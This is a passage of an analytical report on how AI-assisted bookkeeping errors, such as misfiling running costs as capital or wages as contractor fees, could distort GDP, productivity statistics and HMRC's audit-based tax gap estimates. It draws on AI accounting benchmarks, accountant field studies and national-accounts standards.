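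One of the published tasks concerns a law firm that pays some costs on behalf of its clients and recovers the money later. Such costs should appear in its books as an asset, but the firm had recorded $23,500 in fees for outside lawyers as its own expense. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had to check the firm's treatment of these costs. It found a $2,950 labelling mistake but missed the $23,500 error. The asset account had a balance of zero because the fees had been recorded as an expense. The supporting ledger also showed zero, and the model concluded that no correction was necessary.

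Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, attribute about seven in ten of the top models' failures to flawed reasoning. Often a model had the right figure but used a different one in its final entry. Models rarely failed because they couldn't find documents.

Vendors object that nobody keeps books with an AI model alone. *“AI can't do accounting” benchmarks are asking the wrong question*, an article by one vendor in Accounting Today, argues that commercial products combine models with fixed calculation rules, a second AI that checks the first, and human approval. The evidence that such additions improve results is mixed. In the Digits test, tools and business context raised the best general model's score from 81% to 87%. In the APEX-Accounting test, a software environment modelled on Ramp's own raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points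 on average. Accounting firms say a person reviews the AI's work, but neither test included this step.

### Accountants who work with AI

The main field evidence on people working with AI comes from *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025). Choi and Xie surveyed 277 accountants and obtained hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms through a company that sells AI accounting software. According to MIT Sloan's summary, *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, accountants who used the AI closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner and moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as quality checks and talking to clients. Their ledgers also had 12% more categories.

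It is less certain that the AI caused these differences. The accountants chose whether to use it, and well-organised firms may be quicker both to adopt new software and to close their books. Choi and Xie acknowledge the problem in their registration of the study. In their research proposal, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, they planned to use the fact that firms received the software at different times. Comparing each firm with itself before and after would remove lasting differences between firms, but it would not help if firms adopted AI while improving their bookkeeping in other ways.

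Choi and Xie planned a randomised experiment with about 300 accountants and have reported a pilot. In the pilot, participants randomly assigned AI assistance sorted transactions faster and more accurately than the others. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) quotes this result from the paper and also notes that nearly all of the surveyed accountants were customers of the partner company, so they do not represent the profession. One of the study's best-known findings is that AI users supported 55% more clients per week, but CFO Brew (2025) adds that the number of different clients they served overall did not differ significantly.

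Firms with AI finished their books about two weeks after the end of the month, 7.5 days sooner than firms without it. If this difference is real, it could improve official statistics. A firm that has to answer a monthly survey in the third week after the month ends could report from finished books, when it might otherwise have had to estimate.

The effect of finer categories is harder to judge. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) gives the example of payroll, which AI helped to split into categories such as bonuses, benefits and meals. Finer categories help an owner see where the money goes, and could help statisticians too, for instance by separating AI services from other software, as Coyle and Poquiz want. But if a survey asks for total wages and a firm has always entered the balance of its payroll account, moving staff meals to a separate account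 lowers the wages it reports. The series would then show a drop in wages, although the firm pays the same as before and the new figure may fit the survey's definition better than the old one.

The Australian survey application could produce a similar effect automatically. If AI moves some costs into a new account, the respondent's saved selection will not include that account, and the total will omit those costs until the respondent notices.

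The study counted how many accounts a firm used, but a higher count doesn't prove better sorting either. A single transaction misfiled under an otherwise unused account raises the count as much as a correctly filed one.

Choi and Xie also examined how accountants respond to the confidence score the software attaches to each suggestion. Experienced accountants tended to step in when the score was low. According to Murray, junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions at face value, even ones the software had flagged as uncertain. In a passage of the paper quoted by CFO Dive, the researchers write more cautiously that less experienced accountants "may rely on the AI even when its confidence is low".

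Human review therefore seems weakest where inexperienced staff do it. The effect on a statistical total depends on how junior accountants would have performed without the AI. If they would have made more mistakes than the AI, trusting it improves each firm's books, but it also replaces their varied mistakes with ones that recur in the books of the software's other customers.

### How widely firms use it

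No official statistic seems to measure the share of firms that use AI categorisation or the share of transactions it covers. The available figures come mostly from vendors and measure different things.

Automatic sorting of transactions is part of mainstream bookkeeping products. *Transaction Categorization with Relational Deep Learning in QuickBooks* (2025) calls it a key feature of QuickBooks, which serves small and medium-sized businesses, and describes manual review as an ineffective use of owners' or accountants' time. Digits says in *What Is Continuous Close?* that 95% of its transactions enter the books without human intervention. This figure comes from marketing material and covers only one company's customers, but if it is roughly right, hardly anyone checks the software's ordinary decisions there.

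Surveys of accountants differ widely on how many use AI daily. In Choi and Xie's survey, from November 2024 and March 2025, about 10% of respondents used AI in their daily routines and another 10% had never tried it. *The Real AI Story in Tax and Audit Isn't Adoption* (Beastrom, 2026) cites a survey by the information company Thomson Reuters in which 62% of professionals used generative AI daily. The two figures do not show a trend, because the surveys asked different groups of people and the second covered any use of generative AI, such as drafting an email.

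Such questions could also miss much of the AI use in bookkeeping. An owner who clicks "accept" beside a suggested category may not think of that as using AI. The survey would also have to cover machine learning in general, since bookkeeping products used it to suggest categories before language models became common. The software companies would be a better source, because they know how many transactions their models sort and how many of the suggestions customers change.

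Making Tax Digital will probably increase automatic sorting of business records in Britain, because some of the people it covers previously kept paper records or a simple list of payments. The rules in force since April 2026 require a category for each record but do not specify whether a person or a model chooses it.

There seems to be no published evidence on how many firms use AI to answer official surveys. Firms could easily try it, since an assistant with access to the ledger could fill in most of a form on turnover or purchases. In an APEX-Accounting test task about a new tenant, both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported the floor area of one new lease as the total for the whole company. A survey answer could go wrong in the same way, by giving one site's purchases as the company's total. An agency would probably catch a large discrepancy by comparing the answer with the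 firm's previous one, but it could not make that comparison for a new respondent.

### Errors by value and across updates

To predict how AI would affect a statistical total, an agency would need the net value of the software's errors in each category. None of these studies reports that. Digits counts transactions, DualEntry counts questions and APEX-Accounting counts marking criteria, so a £5 mistake can affect the score as much as a £50,000 one.

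Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, come closest to measuring errors in money. They planted errors in the tax filings of simulated Brazilian companies and asked AI agents to find them. They counted each missed error at its expected cost under Brazilian tax law, and each false alarm at 250 reais for the accountant's wasted time. In a comparison they call exploratory, they added an AI agent to a set of fixed rules, and the agent added 9 real findings and 123 false alarms. The combination cost 679 reais less on average than the rules alone, because the few real findings saved more than the many false alarms cost, though the difference could be due to chance. But the false alarms made the combination more expensive in 45 of the 54 companies where the results differed, so which system looks better depends on whether one compares average costs or counts companies.

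Bookkeeping errors can behave the same way, as the example of the laptops and machines showed. But even the costs in *Priced, not passed* don't distinguish overstated expenses from understated ones. Fines for the two kinds of error add up, whereas the errors themselves would offset each other in a national total.

The vendor writing in Accounting Today tried to measure accuracy in dollars but gave up because a single missing document could change a dozen lines of a tax return and make a nearly correct draft look terrible. The vendor now counts the steps a reviewer needs to finish the return, which is sensible for a company selling a time-saving product. But if the reviewer overlooks the missing document, all dozen lines are wrong in the data that statisticians receive, and only the dollar measure would show the error.

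Even less research has examined whether accuracy holds steady when models are updated. In DualEntry's August results, newer versions of Claude Opus scored lower, with Opus 4.6 at 80.2%, Opus 4.8 at 75.3% and Opus 5 at 72.3%. The test has 101 questions, so these gaps amount to five and three answers, and chance may explain some of the decline. Scores also depend on how DualEntry runs the test. Opus 4.6 had scored only 38.6% on an earlier leaderboard, which suggests that the company changed the tools or instructions between rounds.

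Digits' rankings also changed. One list on its website ranked Claude Opus 4.8 above all other general models and showed twelve combinations of model and setting beating the outsourced accountants. In a later list, only four combinations beat the accountants, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 ranked below the accountants at every setting. The company says its own system is 23% more accurate than the best general model, up from 21% in the earlier list. If its own score is still 97.8%, the best general model scored about 79.5%, slightly less than the 81% in the earlier list. A vendor that always switches to the newest model could therefore end up sorting less accurately.

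Performance also depends on the reasoning effort setting, which controls how long the model works on an answer. In the later list, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna beat the accountants at low, medium and high effort, but not at the highest level. A software company could change this setting to save money or time without telling customers, who would see no new version number.

Random variation in one model's answers would largely average out across firms, but a change caused by an update would not, because it affects all of them at once. None of the published rankings shows how many transactions changed category between two versions of a model, or which categories gained or lost money as a result. A software company could find out before each release by running the old and new versions on the same ledgers and comparing the category totals in pounds.

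## Accounting identities: effects on GDP and productivity

Nobody has published the net value of AI bookkeeping errors, but arithmetic is enough to work out how an error of a given size would change official figures. The national accounts use identities, equations that hold by definition. For example, value added equals output minus intermediate consumption.

### Four errors in one firm

A firm with ten workers that produces output worth 1,000 a year and uses purchases worth 600 has value added of 400, or 40 per worker. If its bookkeeping software wrongly records 50 of that spending as capital formation, recorded value added rises to 450, or 45 per worker. Measured productivity rises by 12.5%, although the firm's staff, customers and bills have not changed. The table compares this error with three others.

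| What the software does | Intermediate consumption | Value added | Value added per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files everything correctly | 600 | 400 | 40 |
| Files 50 of running costs as capital formation | 550 | 450 | 45 |
| Files 50 of wages as contractor fees | 650 | 350 | 35 |
| Files 50 of the owner's private spending as a business cost | 650 | 350 | 35 |
| Puts the firm in the wrong industry | 600 | 400 | 40 |

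The effect of misfiling purchases as capital depends on the ratio of purchases to value added. That ratio is 1.5 here, so misfiling 1% of purchases raises measured value added by 1.5%. For a food processor with purchases of 900 and value added of 100, the same error raises it by 9%.

Software might mistake wages for contractor fees if the bank line shows only a transfer to a named person. Recording 50 of wages this way would lower the firm's measured value added from 400 to 350. A real contractor would report the 50 as their own output, but an employee reports no output, so the 50 drops out of GDP. The opposite mistake, recording contractor fees as wages, counts the money twice, once in the firm's value added and once in the contractor's.

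Filing private spending as a business cost lowers the firm's measured value added, as does filing wages as contractor fees. Only the first error also lowers taxable profit, because the firm can deduct both wages and contractor fees.

A wrong industry code distorts the industry figures but leaves the national total unchanged before adjustment for inflation. Suppose the firm has ten workers producing 40 each and belongs to engineering, where the only other firm has ten workers producing 60 each. An AI tool moves it to retail, where the only other firm has ten workers producing 30 each. Average output per worker rises from 50 to 60 in engineering and from 30 to 35 in retail. Both industries seem to improve, but the average across all thirty workers is still 43.3. Adjusting for inflation could change the national total too, because the agency would apply retail prices to an engineering firm.

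### From a higher level to faster growth

Errors like these affect measured growth only while they are becoming more or less common. As an illustration, not an estimate, suppose AI bookkeeping spreads over five years and raises recorded value added across the economy by a total of 0.5%. Measured productivity growth would be about 0.1 percentage points a year higher during those five years. It would then fall back by the same amount, which could look like a slowdown.

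If the whole economy had the same proportions as the example firm, the software would produce this effect by wrongly moving only a net one-third of 1% of purchases from running costs to capital.

Better records could produce the same growth. Suppose the sources for GDP had the same 10% shortfall that Black found in VAT-based value added. If AI closed a twentieth of that shortfall, for instance by keeping private spending from being recorded as a business cost, measured value added would rise by about 0.5%. Its level would be more accurate, but the extra growth would still be false because output had not risen.

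An extra 0.1 percentage points would be hard to notice in the headline figures. ONS (2026) estimates that UK output per hour grew by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first estimated growth over the same period at 2.1% for US businesses outside farming (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then revised it to 2.4% in December (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The revision was three times as large as the yearly effect in the illustration.

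How agencies estimate hours worked can matter even more. ONS changed its headline method in November 2026. With the same value added, output per hour in the third quarter was 8.8% above its 2019 average under the new method, compared with 3.4% under the old one. That is a difference of about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year.

The UK's labour survey also shows how better measurement can distort measured productivity growth. The Productivity Institute's *The boom in the denominator* explains that the survey used to capture too few employed people, which overstated productivity growth. The improved survey counts more of them, which now makes productivity growth look too slow.

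The illustration matters more for multifactor productivity, which BLS calls total factor productivity. This is the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. *Total factor productivity, 2025* (BLS, 2026) attributes 0.9 percentage points of that year's 2.2% growth in US labour productivity to more capital per hour, 0.4 to changes in the workforce's age, education and sex, and 0.8 to total factor productivity. (The parts do not sum to 2.2 because of rounding.) An error of 0.1 points would be an eighth of the total factor productivity figure.

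ONS estimates that UK multifactor productivity was 0.7% lower in 2024 than in 2019. A cumulative error of 0.5% over those five years would be about 70% as large as the estimated change. ONS has no newer figure because it has paused the next release of *Annual multi-factor productivity, market sector, UK* while it improves its methods.

Misfiling running costs as investment would inflate multifactor productivity only temporarily. Agencies estimate a country's capital by adding each year's investment to the existing stock and subtracting depreciation. When the example firm first misfiles 50 of running costs, its recorded output jumps but its recorded capital has barely begun to grow, so most of the gain counts as multifactor productivity. If the firm misfiles another 50 every year, the nonexistent assets accumulate in its recorded capital, and statisticians attribute more of the output to capital.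 Multifactor productivity would return to roughly its old level, but labour productivity would stay too high.

The error in net value added, which is calculated by subtracting depreciation, would shrink in a similar way. If the agency assumes that the assets last five years and lose equal value each year, depreciation on them reaches 50 in the fifth year and cancels the error.

### Where firms' books enter the accounts

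In Britain, sales figures are the first to enter GDP estimates. In December 2017 ONS began using VAT turnover from 630,000 businesses alongside the 8,200 survey questionnaires it receives from small and medium-sized firms. Its 2017 plan was to take only growth rates from the VAT data at first, for businesses that made up about a quarter of monthly output, and to keep taking the level from the Annual Business Survey.

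Misfiled purchases would therefore hardly affect the first estimates of GDP. ONS explains in its account of the 2026 revisions that it can measure output and intermediate consumption separately only in annual data, so the errors would appear later, in a revision. ONS published detailed value added for 2024 in its 2026 accounts. On the same timetable, errors in firms' 2026 ledgers would reach the detailed accounts in 2028.

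Black notes that ONS can't complete the Annual Business Survey until firms' annual accounts are available. By then an accountant has often checked the year's books and may have corrected some of the software's mistakes. About 20,000 firms with more than 250 workers receive the survey every year, but ONS only samples smaller firms and scales up their answers, which multiplies any uncorrected mistake in a sampled firm's records.

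ONS selects firms for its surveys from a register of about 2.7 million businesses, so a wrong industry code in the register can affect several surveys at once. The register's data comes mainly from VAT and payroll tax records, according to the UK government's *Digital and technologies economic statistics technical report*. Tax data on company profits and self-employment also enter the income measure of GDP, which adds up what people and firms earn from production.

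In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates headline GDP by adding up spending. It estimates most business investment in equipment from sellers' data, taking producers' shipments, adding imports, subtracting exports, and dividing the rest among households, government and firms. A buyer that misrecords a subscription as equipment therefore does not change the shipments data. However, the division among users is based partly on surveys of businesses, so buyers' records still have some effect on the investment estimate.

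US company tax returns matter more for gross domestic income, which BEA measures by adding up earnings, than for GDP. BEA estimates profits largely from tax data and corrects for under-reporting using evidence that includes tax audits. If firms recorded running costs as assets on their returns, income before depreciation would rise, but headline GDP might not. BEA publishes the difference between the two measures as the "statistical discrepancy". BLS bases the output in its headline productivity figures on GDP data, so those figures are less exposed to this error than British ones.

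### What the agencies can catch

Both countries use wages to estimate the value of the software that firms write for themselves. Statisticians multiply the number of staff who write software by their pay and the share of their time spent on it, then add an allowance for overheads. The estimate is the same whether a firm's ledger shows its programmers' salaries as running costs or as an asset.

ONS also surveys firms separately about their investment. If the person who fills in the survey follows the definitions and checks the invoices, the answer may be right even though the ledger is wrong. Automatic editing of survey answers does little to fix small, steady errors.

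The broadest check is balancing the supply and use tables. In *Developments and Challenges in Production of Supply and Use Tables*, ONS describes the tables' primary purpose as balancing the three measures of GDP, which add up production, spending and income. For each product, the total supplied by producers and importers must also equal the total used. ONS compares firms' figures with other sources, including trade, wage and household spending data, and resolves the differences.

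This exposes some of the errors in the example:

- **Private spending.** If owners' groceries appear as business purchases while household spending data still include them, the tables show more food in use than anyone supplied.
- **Wages filed as contractor fees.** Payroll tax records still show the wages, so income exceeds production.
- **The wrong product.** If firms file software as consultancy, software publishers seem to sell more than their customers buy.

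Even then, the agency sees only a gap between two sources and has to decide which one to trust. All sources contain some error, so a gap worth 0.5% of GDP, spread across many products, could easily look like ordinary noise.

Running costs recorded as capital spending can pass every check. Suppose the example firm uses the same faulty ledger for all its survey answers and tax returns. All three measures of GDP then rise by 50, so they still agree. The production measure rises because recorded intermediate consumption is lower, the spending measure because recorded investment is higher, and the income measure because the firm has deducted less from its profit. Supply and use of the product also balance, because the supplier's sale still has a matching purchase, which the tables now show as investment instead of intermediate consumption.

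Wage-based estimates do not help with purchased software, and the US method protects mainly the spending measure. This leaves a good deal of spending near the boundary between investment and current expenses. In *Energy, goods and services used by UK businesses* (2026), ONS lists computer programming and consultancy, and rental and leasing, among firms' largest purchases apart from energy. For both, the contract terms can determine whether the buyer has acquired an asset.

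Recording a purchase under the wrong product heading can also change real GDP, even when total spending is right. ONS now adjusts output and intermediate consumption for inflation separately, a method called double deflation. Suppose a firm spends 100 on computing services whose price has fallen by 10%, which is 111 in the earlier year's prices. If the software files the payment as rent, and rents have risen by 5%, the adjusted figure is 95. Real intermediate consumption is then 16 too low and real value added 16 too high.

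### AI as an asset under the new standard

The boundary between assets and running costs will soon matter more for AI itself. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard for compiling GDP, recognises AI as a distinct type of software.

The reasoning appears in the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' guidance note for the new edition, *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*. The group proposed a software category with AI as a separate line inside it, and defined AI as a program that can recognise, reason, communicate and predict in ways that emulate people. Software already counts as an asset, so the new line does not in itself add to GDP. If a firm files an AI system under other software, total investment stays the same and only the AI line is wrong.

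Confusing an asset with a service is more serious. The Working Group applies the existing rules for software licences, under which the treatment depends on the terms of payment. The AI counts as an asset only if the firm also expects to use it in production for more than a year and bears the risks and rewards of ownership.

| Terms of payment | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| One payment for several years' use | Capital formation |
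| Regular payments under a multi-year contract that makes the user the economic owner | Capital formation |
| Regular payments without a long-term contract | Intermediate consumption |
| A large first payment, then smaller ones | Capital formation for the first, intermediate consumption for the rest |

Suppose a firm pays an AI supplier £12,000 at the start of a licence and then £1,000 a month. Under the last rule, the £12,000 is investment and the monthly payments are running costs, but the bank feed shows the same payee for both. Software that has learned to file this supplier under "subscriptions" will file every payment that way, and value added will be £12,000 too low. The error therefore reduces GDP, unlike the one in the earlier example, which raised it.

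One invoice may also cover items that are recorded differently. The Working Group wants fees for ongoing data services, such as weather and location data for a self-driving tractor, to count as intermediate consumption. The AI inside the tractor counts as part of the tractor. If a firm builds its own AI, the cost of preparing the training data belongs under data assets, to avoid counting it twice. But the price of AI bought from a supplier may include that cost, so the same system can have a different value depending on who built it.

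The Working Group expects that businesses can separate AI spending in their accounts by what the program can do. That seems optimistic for small firms. Few of them need a separate heading for this spending, and they keep their books to satisfy tax and accounting rules, not the SNA. A human bookkeeper is unlikely to look up who bears the risks of ownership for a £200 payment. AI could do better if the software company gave it the contract and the SNA's rules, because it could check every licence at little cost. But the firm would gain nothing from this, so statistical agencies would probably have to ask for it.

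The treatment also affects how improvements in AI are recorded. According to the Working Group, if a firm subscribes to a model that gets better, statisticians should record a fall in the subscription's price. If the firm owns the model, they should record more services from its capital. Confusing a subscription with an owned model therefore also puts the improvement in the wrong part of the accounts.

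Agencies are still working out how to produce the new figures. In *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, a presentation for the International Monetary Fund, Strassner describes trial estimates of the value of AI software as a high-priority next step. He says the basic rule is to value purchased AI at market prices and AI that firms make themselves at what it cost to produce.

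### What the accounts miss even with perfect books

Coyle and Poquiz argue that current statistics will measure AI's effect on the economy poorly because agencies take years to update their categories, data collection and concepts. Most of their argument would hold even if every firm filed every purchase correctly.

Much AI use involves no payment. Coyle and Poquiz cite 2025 figures of 15.5 million subscribers to ChatGPT's standard paid service, out of some 400 million weekly users. The accounts record the subscriptions but not what the other users gain. Firms also receive AI as part of products they already buy, such as office software, so no separate transaction shows its value.

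Even a complete record of purchases would not show how firms had reorganised their work. Coyle and Poquiz draw a comparison with the steam engine, for which tables of inputs and outputs would have shown more engines and more cotton, but not the rise of the factory. They note that surveys of AI adoption usually record whether a firm uses AI, but not which services it uses or how much they are worth.

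GDP can also miss improvements in quality. If AI helps a hospital diagnose patients more accurately at the same cost, output measured by cost does not change. Ideally, price indices would capture such improvements, but services that change quickly are hard to compare from one year to the next. Similarly, valuing a design or a piece of music at cost can understate its value, since AI can now produce one for almost nothing.

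AI can reduce recorded output while making people better off. If a chatbot correctly tells patients that they do not need an appointment, the health system records fewer transactions. Coyle and Poquiz call this "output-saving technical change" and want agencies to collect more data on tasks, outcomes and how people spend their time.

Not all of this is an error in GDP. Coyle and Poquiz acknowledge that GDP measures production, not welfare, so it excludes people's enjoyment of a free chatbot by design. When an employee uses a free tool at work, any gain can still appear in the firm's sales or costs, although the accounts do not attribute it to AI. For productivity statistics, their strongest argument is that quality improvements go unmeasured even though they belong in real output under the present definition.

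A perfect ledger would correct the error that misfiled purchases cause in the example firm's value added of 450, but an agency still could not use it to measure how much better a diagnosis had become.

### Two problems in one productivity figure

A published productivity figure can reflect both problems as well as real gains from AI. The next table shows the firm with ten workers again, assuming that prices do not change and the firm makes no other investment. Value added is again per year.

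| What happens | Recorded output | Intermediate consumption | Capital formation | Value added per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 600 | 0 | 40 |
| AI planning saves 20 of fuel | 1,000 | 580 | 0 | 42 |
| A multi-year AI licence costing 20 replaces 20 of outside services | 1,000 | 580 | 20 | 42 |
| Software files 20 of running costs as capital | 1,000 | 580 | 20 | 42 |
| AI makes the product better, but the price index misses it | 1,000 | 600 | 0 | 40 |

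The fuel saving is the kind of gain that Coyle and Poquiz describe at the airline Qantas, which uses AI to plan flight routes. It has the same effect on value added per worker as a filing error. An analyst could tell the two apart by checking capital formation, which rises only with the error.

That check fails for the firm that really has bought a licence, because all its figures match those of the firm with misfiled costs. The agency might be able to distinguish the two over time, since a firm that has paid once for several years' use has nothing to pay the next year, whereas misfiled subscriptions would appear as new investment every month. But across thousands of firms that buy licences in different years, real purchases would also look like a steady flow, so the agency would need to see contracts or a sample of transactions.

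Multifactor productivity does not solve this, because it is a residual. Coyle and Poquiz point out that it gives little insight into why productivity has risen. In the first year, the residual would include both the real fuel saving and most of the effect of the misfiled costs.

The two problems can also cancel out. Suppose the better product in the last row is really worth 20 more, and the firm's software also misfiles 20 of running costs as capital. Recorded value added is then 42 per worker, which happens to be correct. If the software company later fixes the misfiling, the figure falls to 40, and the firm could appear to have lost its gains from AI.

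## Random audit data: how tax gaps are estimated

To estimate the tax gap, a tax authority tries to work out how wrong firms' reported figures are, whereas a statistical agency compiling GDP mostly accepts them, apart from some editing. For many taxes, the authority does this by auditing a small random sample of returns. AI bookkeeping could change how much tax firms fail to pay, how much of it auditors find, or both, and readers can't tell which from a change in the published estimate.

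### Top-down estimates

HMRC estimates the VAT gap mainly from the top down. It uses outside data on consumption to calculate how much VAT that spending should have produced, then subtracts the VAT it received. This method doesn't require examining firms' books. On this measure, the gap fell from 14.1% of the VAT due in 2005–06 to 6.6% in 2024–25.

If bookkeeping software led firms to reclaim VAT on private purchases, receipts would fall and the estimated gap would correctly rise. Errors in the spending data, however, make the estimate wrong. For example, if the VAT due is 100 and receipts are 93.4, the gap is 6.6%. If statisticians overstate taxable spending by 1%, the VAT due appears to be 101 and the gap 7.5%, even though firms paid the same tax.

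The consumer spending data come from ONS, and HMRC lists updates to them among the main reasons its 2026 edition changed earlier estimates. An error that AI bookkeeping introduces into the national accounts could therefore spread to the VAT gap estimate if it affects the consumer spending figures.

### From a random sample to a national figure

HMRC estimates the gap for direct taxes, such as those on income and profits, mostly by finding unpaid tax in individual cases and scaling up the results. It uses random audits for small companies and self-employed people. For larger companies, it uses audits of risky cases, with a statistical correction because such cases are not typical. HMRC estimates about 12% of the total tax gap with simple models because it has no direct measurements for those parts.

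Corporation tax, which companies pay on their profits, accounts for about half of the small-business tax gap. HMRC's estimate for small companies takes six steps, shown here with invented audit results:

1. **Draw returns at random.** HMRC picks 300 of two million companies.
2. **Audit them.** The auditors find £1.5 million of under-declared tax, an average of £5,000 per company.
3. **Scale up.** Two million companies at £5,000 each make £10 billion.
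4. **Apply a non-detection multiplier.** This allows for tax that the auditors missed. A multiplier of 1.376 raises the total to £13.8 billion, the gross tax gap.
5. **Subtract compliance yield.** HMRC recovers £0.1 billion through its enquiries.
6. **Add non-payment.** Companies declare another £0.3 billion but never pay it, which brings the tax gap to £14.0 billion.

The real figures for 2022–23 were similar. HMRC estimated a gross gap of £14.8 billion, subtracted £0.1 billion of compliance yield and added £0.3 billion of non-payment. The result, £15.0 billion, was about 45% of the corporation tax that small companies owed. Almost all of the gap came from the audit findings and the multiplier.

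Audits take years to complete. HMRC's June 2026 edition was the first to use random audits for the 2022–23 estimate, and its figures for the next two years assume that companies kept under-declaring the same percentage of their tax. On the same timetable, audits of returns for 2026–27 would first affect the published figures in 2030. Neidle (2026) adds in *Cash is our preferred method of payment* that the figures for self-employed people may lag even further.

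HMRC also smooths some of its series with rolling averages, which combine several years' audits. In 2026 it began doing this for more of its small-business estimates because it had reduced the number of audits. If AI suddenly improved or worsened firms' tax returns, the published series would show only a gradual change.

Random audits of returns cannot cover firms that file none, and they are unlikely to expose companies that falsely claim to be dormant. HMRC estimates those losses separately, with great uncertainty. Software might reveal some of these firms. An employee of a tax-filing company told Neidle that after HMRC closed its own corporation tax filing service in March 2026, many of the companies that switched to the employer's product turned out to have traded for years while filing as dormant or not at all. This is only an anecdote, but if such companies start filing as trading companies,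 random audits can pick up their mistakes, so the audit-based estimate could rise even though more firms are paying tax.

### Estimating what auditors miss

An audit can miss unpaid tax because the auditor is inexperienced, the taxpayer hides something, or nobody has outside data to check the return against. HMRC's *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020) gives these reasons and compares ways to estimate the amount missed.

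The oldest method uses third-party data, meaning information from employers and others who know what a taxpayer received. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the IRS had auditors examine returns without these data, then compared their findings with the data to see how much income they had missed. The method does not work for cash income that no third party reports, and it is hard to repeat because auditors now have the third-party data from the start.

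HMRC adopted the American multipliers in 2005. It divided its own audit findings into types of error and applied the closest American multiplier to each. The overall multiplier was 1.376 for small companies, which means that auditors find about 73% of the under-declared tax, and 1.908 for self-employed people's business income, which means that they find 52%. HMRC used the same values in every edition from 2009 to 2020. For its lower estimates, it assumed that auditors missed nothing, and for its upper estimates it used multipliers of 1.859 for small companies and 3.075 for the self-employed.

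Detection-controlled estimation instead compares auditors. Suppose two auditors check similar returns, and the first finds £900 of under-declared tax per return while the second finds £600. After allowing for differences between the cases, the method would infer that the second auditor missed a third of what the first would have found, and raise the second auditor's results by half. It adjusts everyone's findings to the level of the best auditor, who may still miss some under-declared tax.

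The method needs at least 15 comparable cases per auditor. The IRS combined six years of data, with about 13,000 audits a year, to reach that minimum. HMRC consulted academics at the University of Westminster and tried the method on its own audits, but each caseworker had handled too few for a robust model. It also considered using the newer American results, but the IRS had calculated them for groups of taxpayers that do not match British ones.

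HMRC therefore turned to expert panels, using the Delphi technique. Experienced auditors from different regions discuss in small groups why audits miss tax. Each then estimates the losses anonymously, sees the group's average and estimates again. The average of the third-round estimates becomes the multiplier. Panels are relatively cheap, and HMRC can convene another one if audit practice changes. But nobody can replicate the result, because it depends on who takes part.

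HMRC first used panels in 2020, for audits of self-employed and other individual taxpayers selected by risk. It planned to replace the American multipliers in its other estimates. TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* (2026) notes that HMRC has since changed the multiplier it applies to earlier years of the small-business series. The value of 1.376 is therefore out of date, but it still illustrates the arithmetic.

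### The British small-company series

The estimated corporation tax gap for small companies has risen steeply. In the table, the figures for 2011–12 and 2023–24 come from the accounting firm KPMG, and the rest come from HMRC.

| Tax year | Gap as a share of tax due | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 9.2% | Random audits |
| 2018–19 | 24.3% | Random audits |
| 2019–20 | 34.6% | Random audits |
| 2020–21 | 38.8% | Random audits |
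| 2021–22 | 42.4% | Random audits |
| 2022–23 | 44.8% | Random audits |
| 2023–24 | 44.5% | Projection |
| 2024–25 | 44.6% | Projection |

The share of small companies that under-declared tax on their returns rose from 20% in 2018–19 to 55% in 2022–23. About three quarters of the incorrect returns were wrong by more than £1,000 of tax.

HMRC attributes part of the jump in 2019–20 to improvements in how it carries out and records its checks, but says it cannot separate this effect from changes in companies' behaviour with current data. Tax Policy Associates (2024), Neidle's organisation, quotes an earlier HMRC statement that a review had found its caseworkers "more likely to detect non-compliance" in the random audits for 2019–20 and 2020–21.

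Neidle argues that the new practices can be only part of the explanation, because the gap kept rising for two more years. But the rolling average would spread even a single jump over several years, which weakens this argument. For a related series, HMRC averages three years and gives the current year double weight. If it did the same here, averaging each year with the two before it, a single jump of 18.1 percentage points in 2019–20 would appear as annual rises of about 9.1, 4.5 and 4.5 points. The published rises were 10.3, 4.2 and 3.6 points.

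A single change in 2019–20, in either auditing or companies' behaviour, could therefore explain most of the pattern up to 2021–22. It would not explain the further rise of 2.4 points in 2022–23, or the increase from 9.2% to 24.3% before the break. HMRC describes those earlier years as "broadly stable with some fluctuation", which is hard to reconcile with KPMG's figure.

Neidle also notes that errors became more common among self-employed people but not among individuals without a business. This is evidence against a general decline in honesty after the pandemic, but the difference could also have arisen because HMRC became better at auditing businesses in particular.

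The VAT gap fell from 8.3% to 6.6% between 2018–19 and 2024–25, according to TaxWatch's *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* (2026). Companies that hide sales often underpay both VAT and corporation tax, so a surge in hidden sales should have raised the VAT gap. The fall is only weak evidence against such a surge, because the VAT gap covers businesses of all sizes and many small companies are not registered for VAT.

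HMRC's charts now include an indicative range for the earlier years, which assumes that non-compliance was at recent levels. A senior HMRC official quoted by TaxWatch said that, given this range, the overall tax gap had probably been broadly stable as a share of receipts over the last few years. HMRC does not treat the range as an official statistic and plans to work on a corrected series for its 2027 edition.

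The estimate would be uncertain even without the break. TaxWatch reports that it rests on audits of 337 companies, about one in 6,000, and gives a range of £9 billion to £23 billion without stating the year. For 2024–25, Neidle cites a range of £10.9 billion to £28.3 billion around the central estimate of £17.3 billion. Neidle converts this to between 28% and 72% of the tax due, apparently by holding the total due constant. But HMRC defines the total as the gap plus the tax it expects to receive, so a larger gap means a larger total. On that definition, the range is 34% to 57%.

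In 2026, HMRC raised the uncertainty rating of this estimate from "medium" to "high". As a result, the share of the total UK tax gap rated "high" for uncertainty rose from 8% to 35%.

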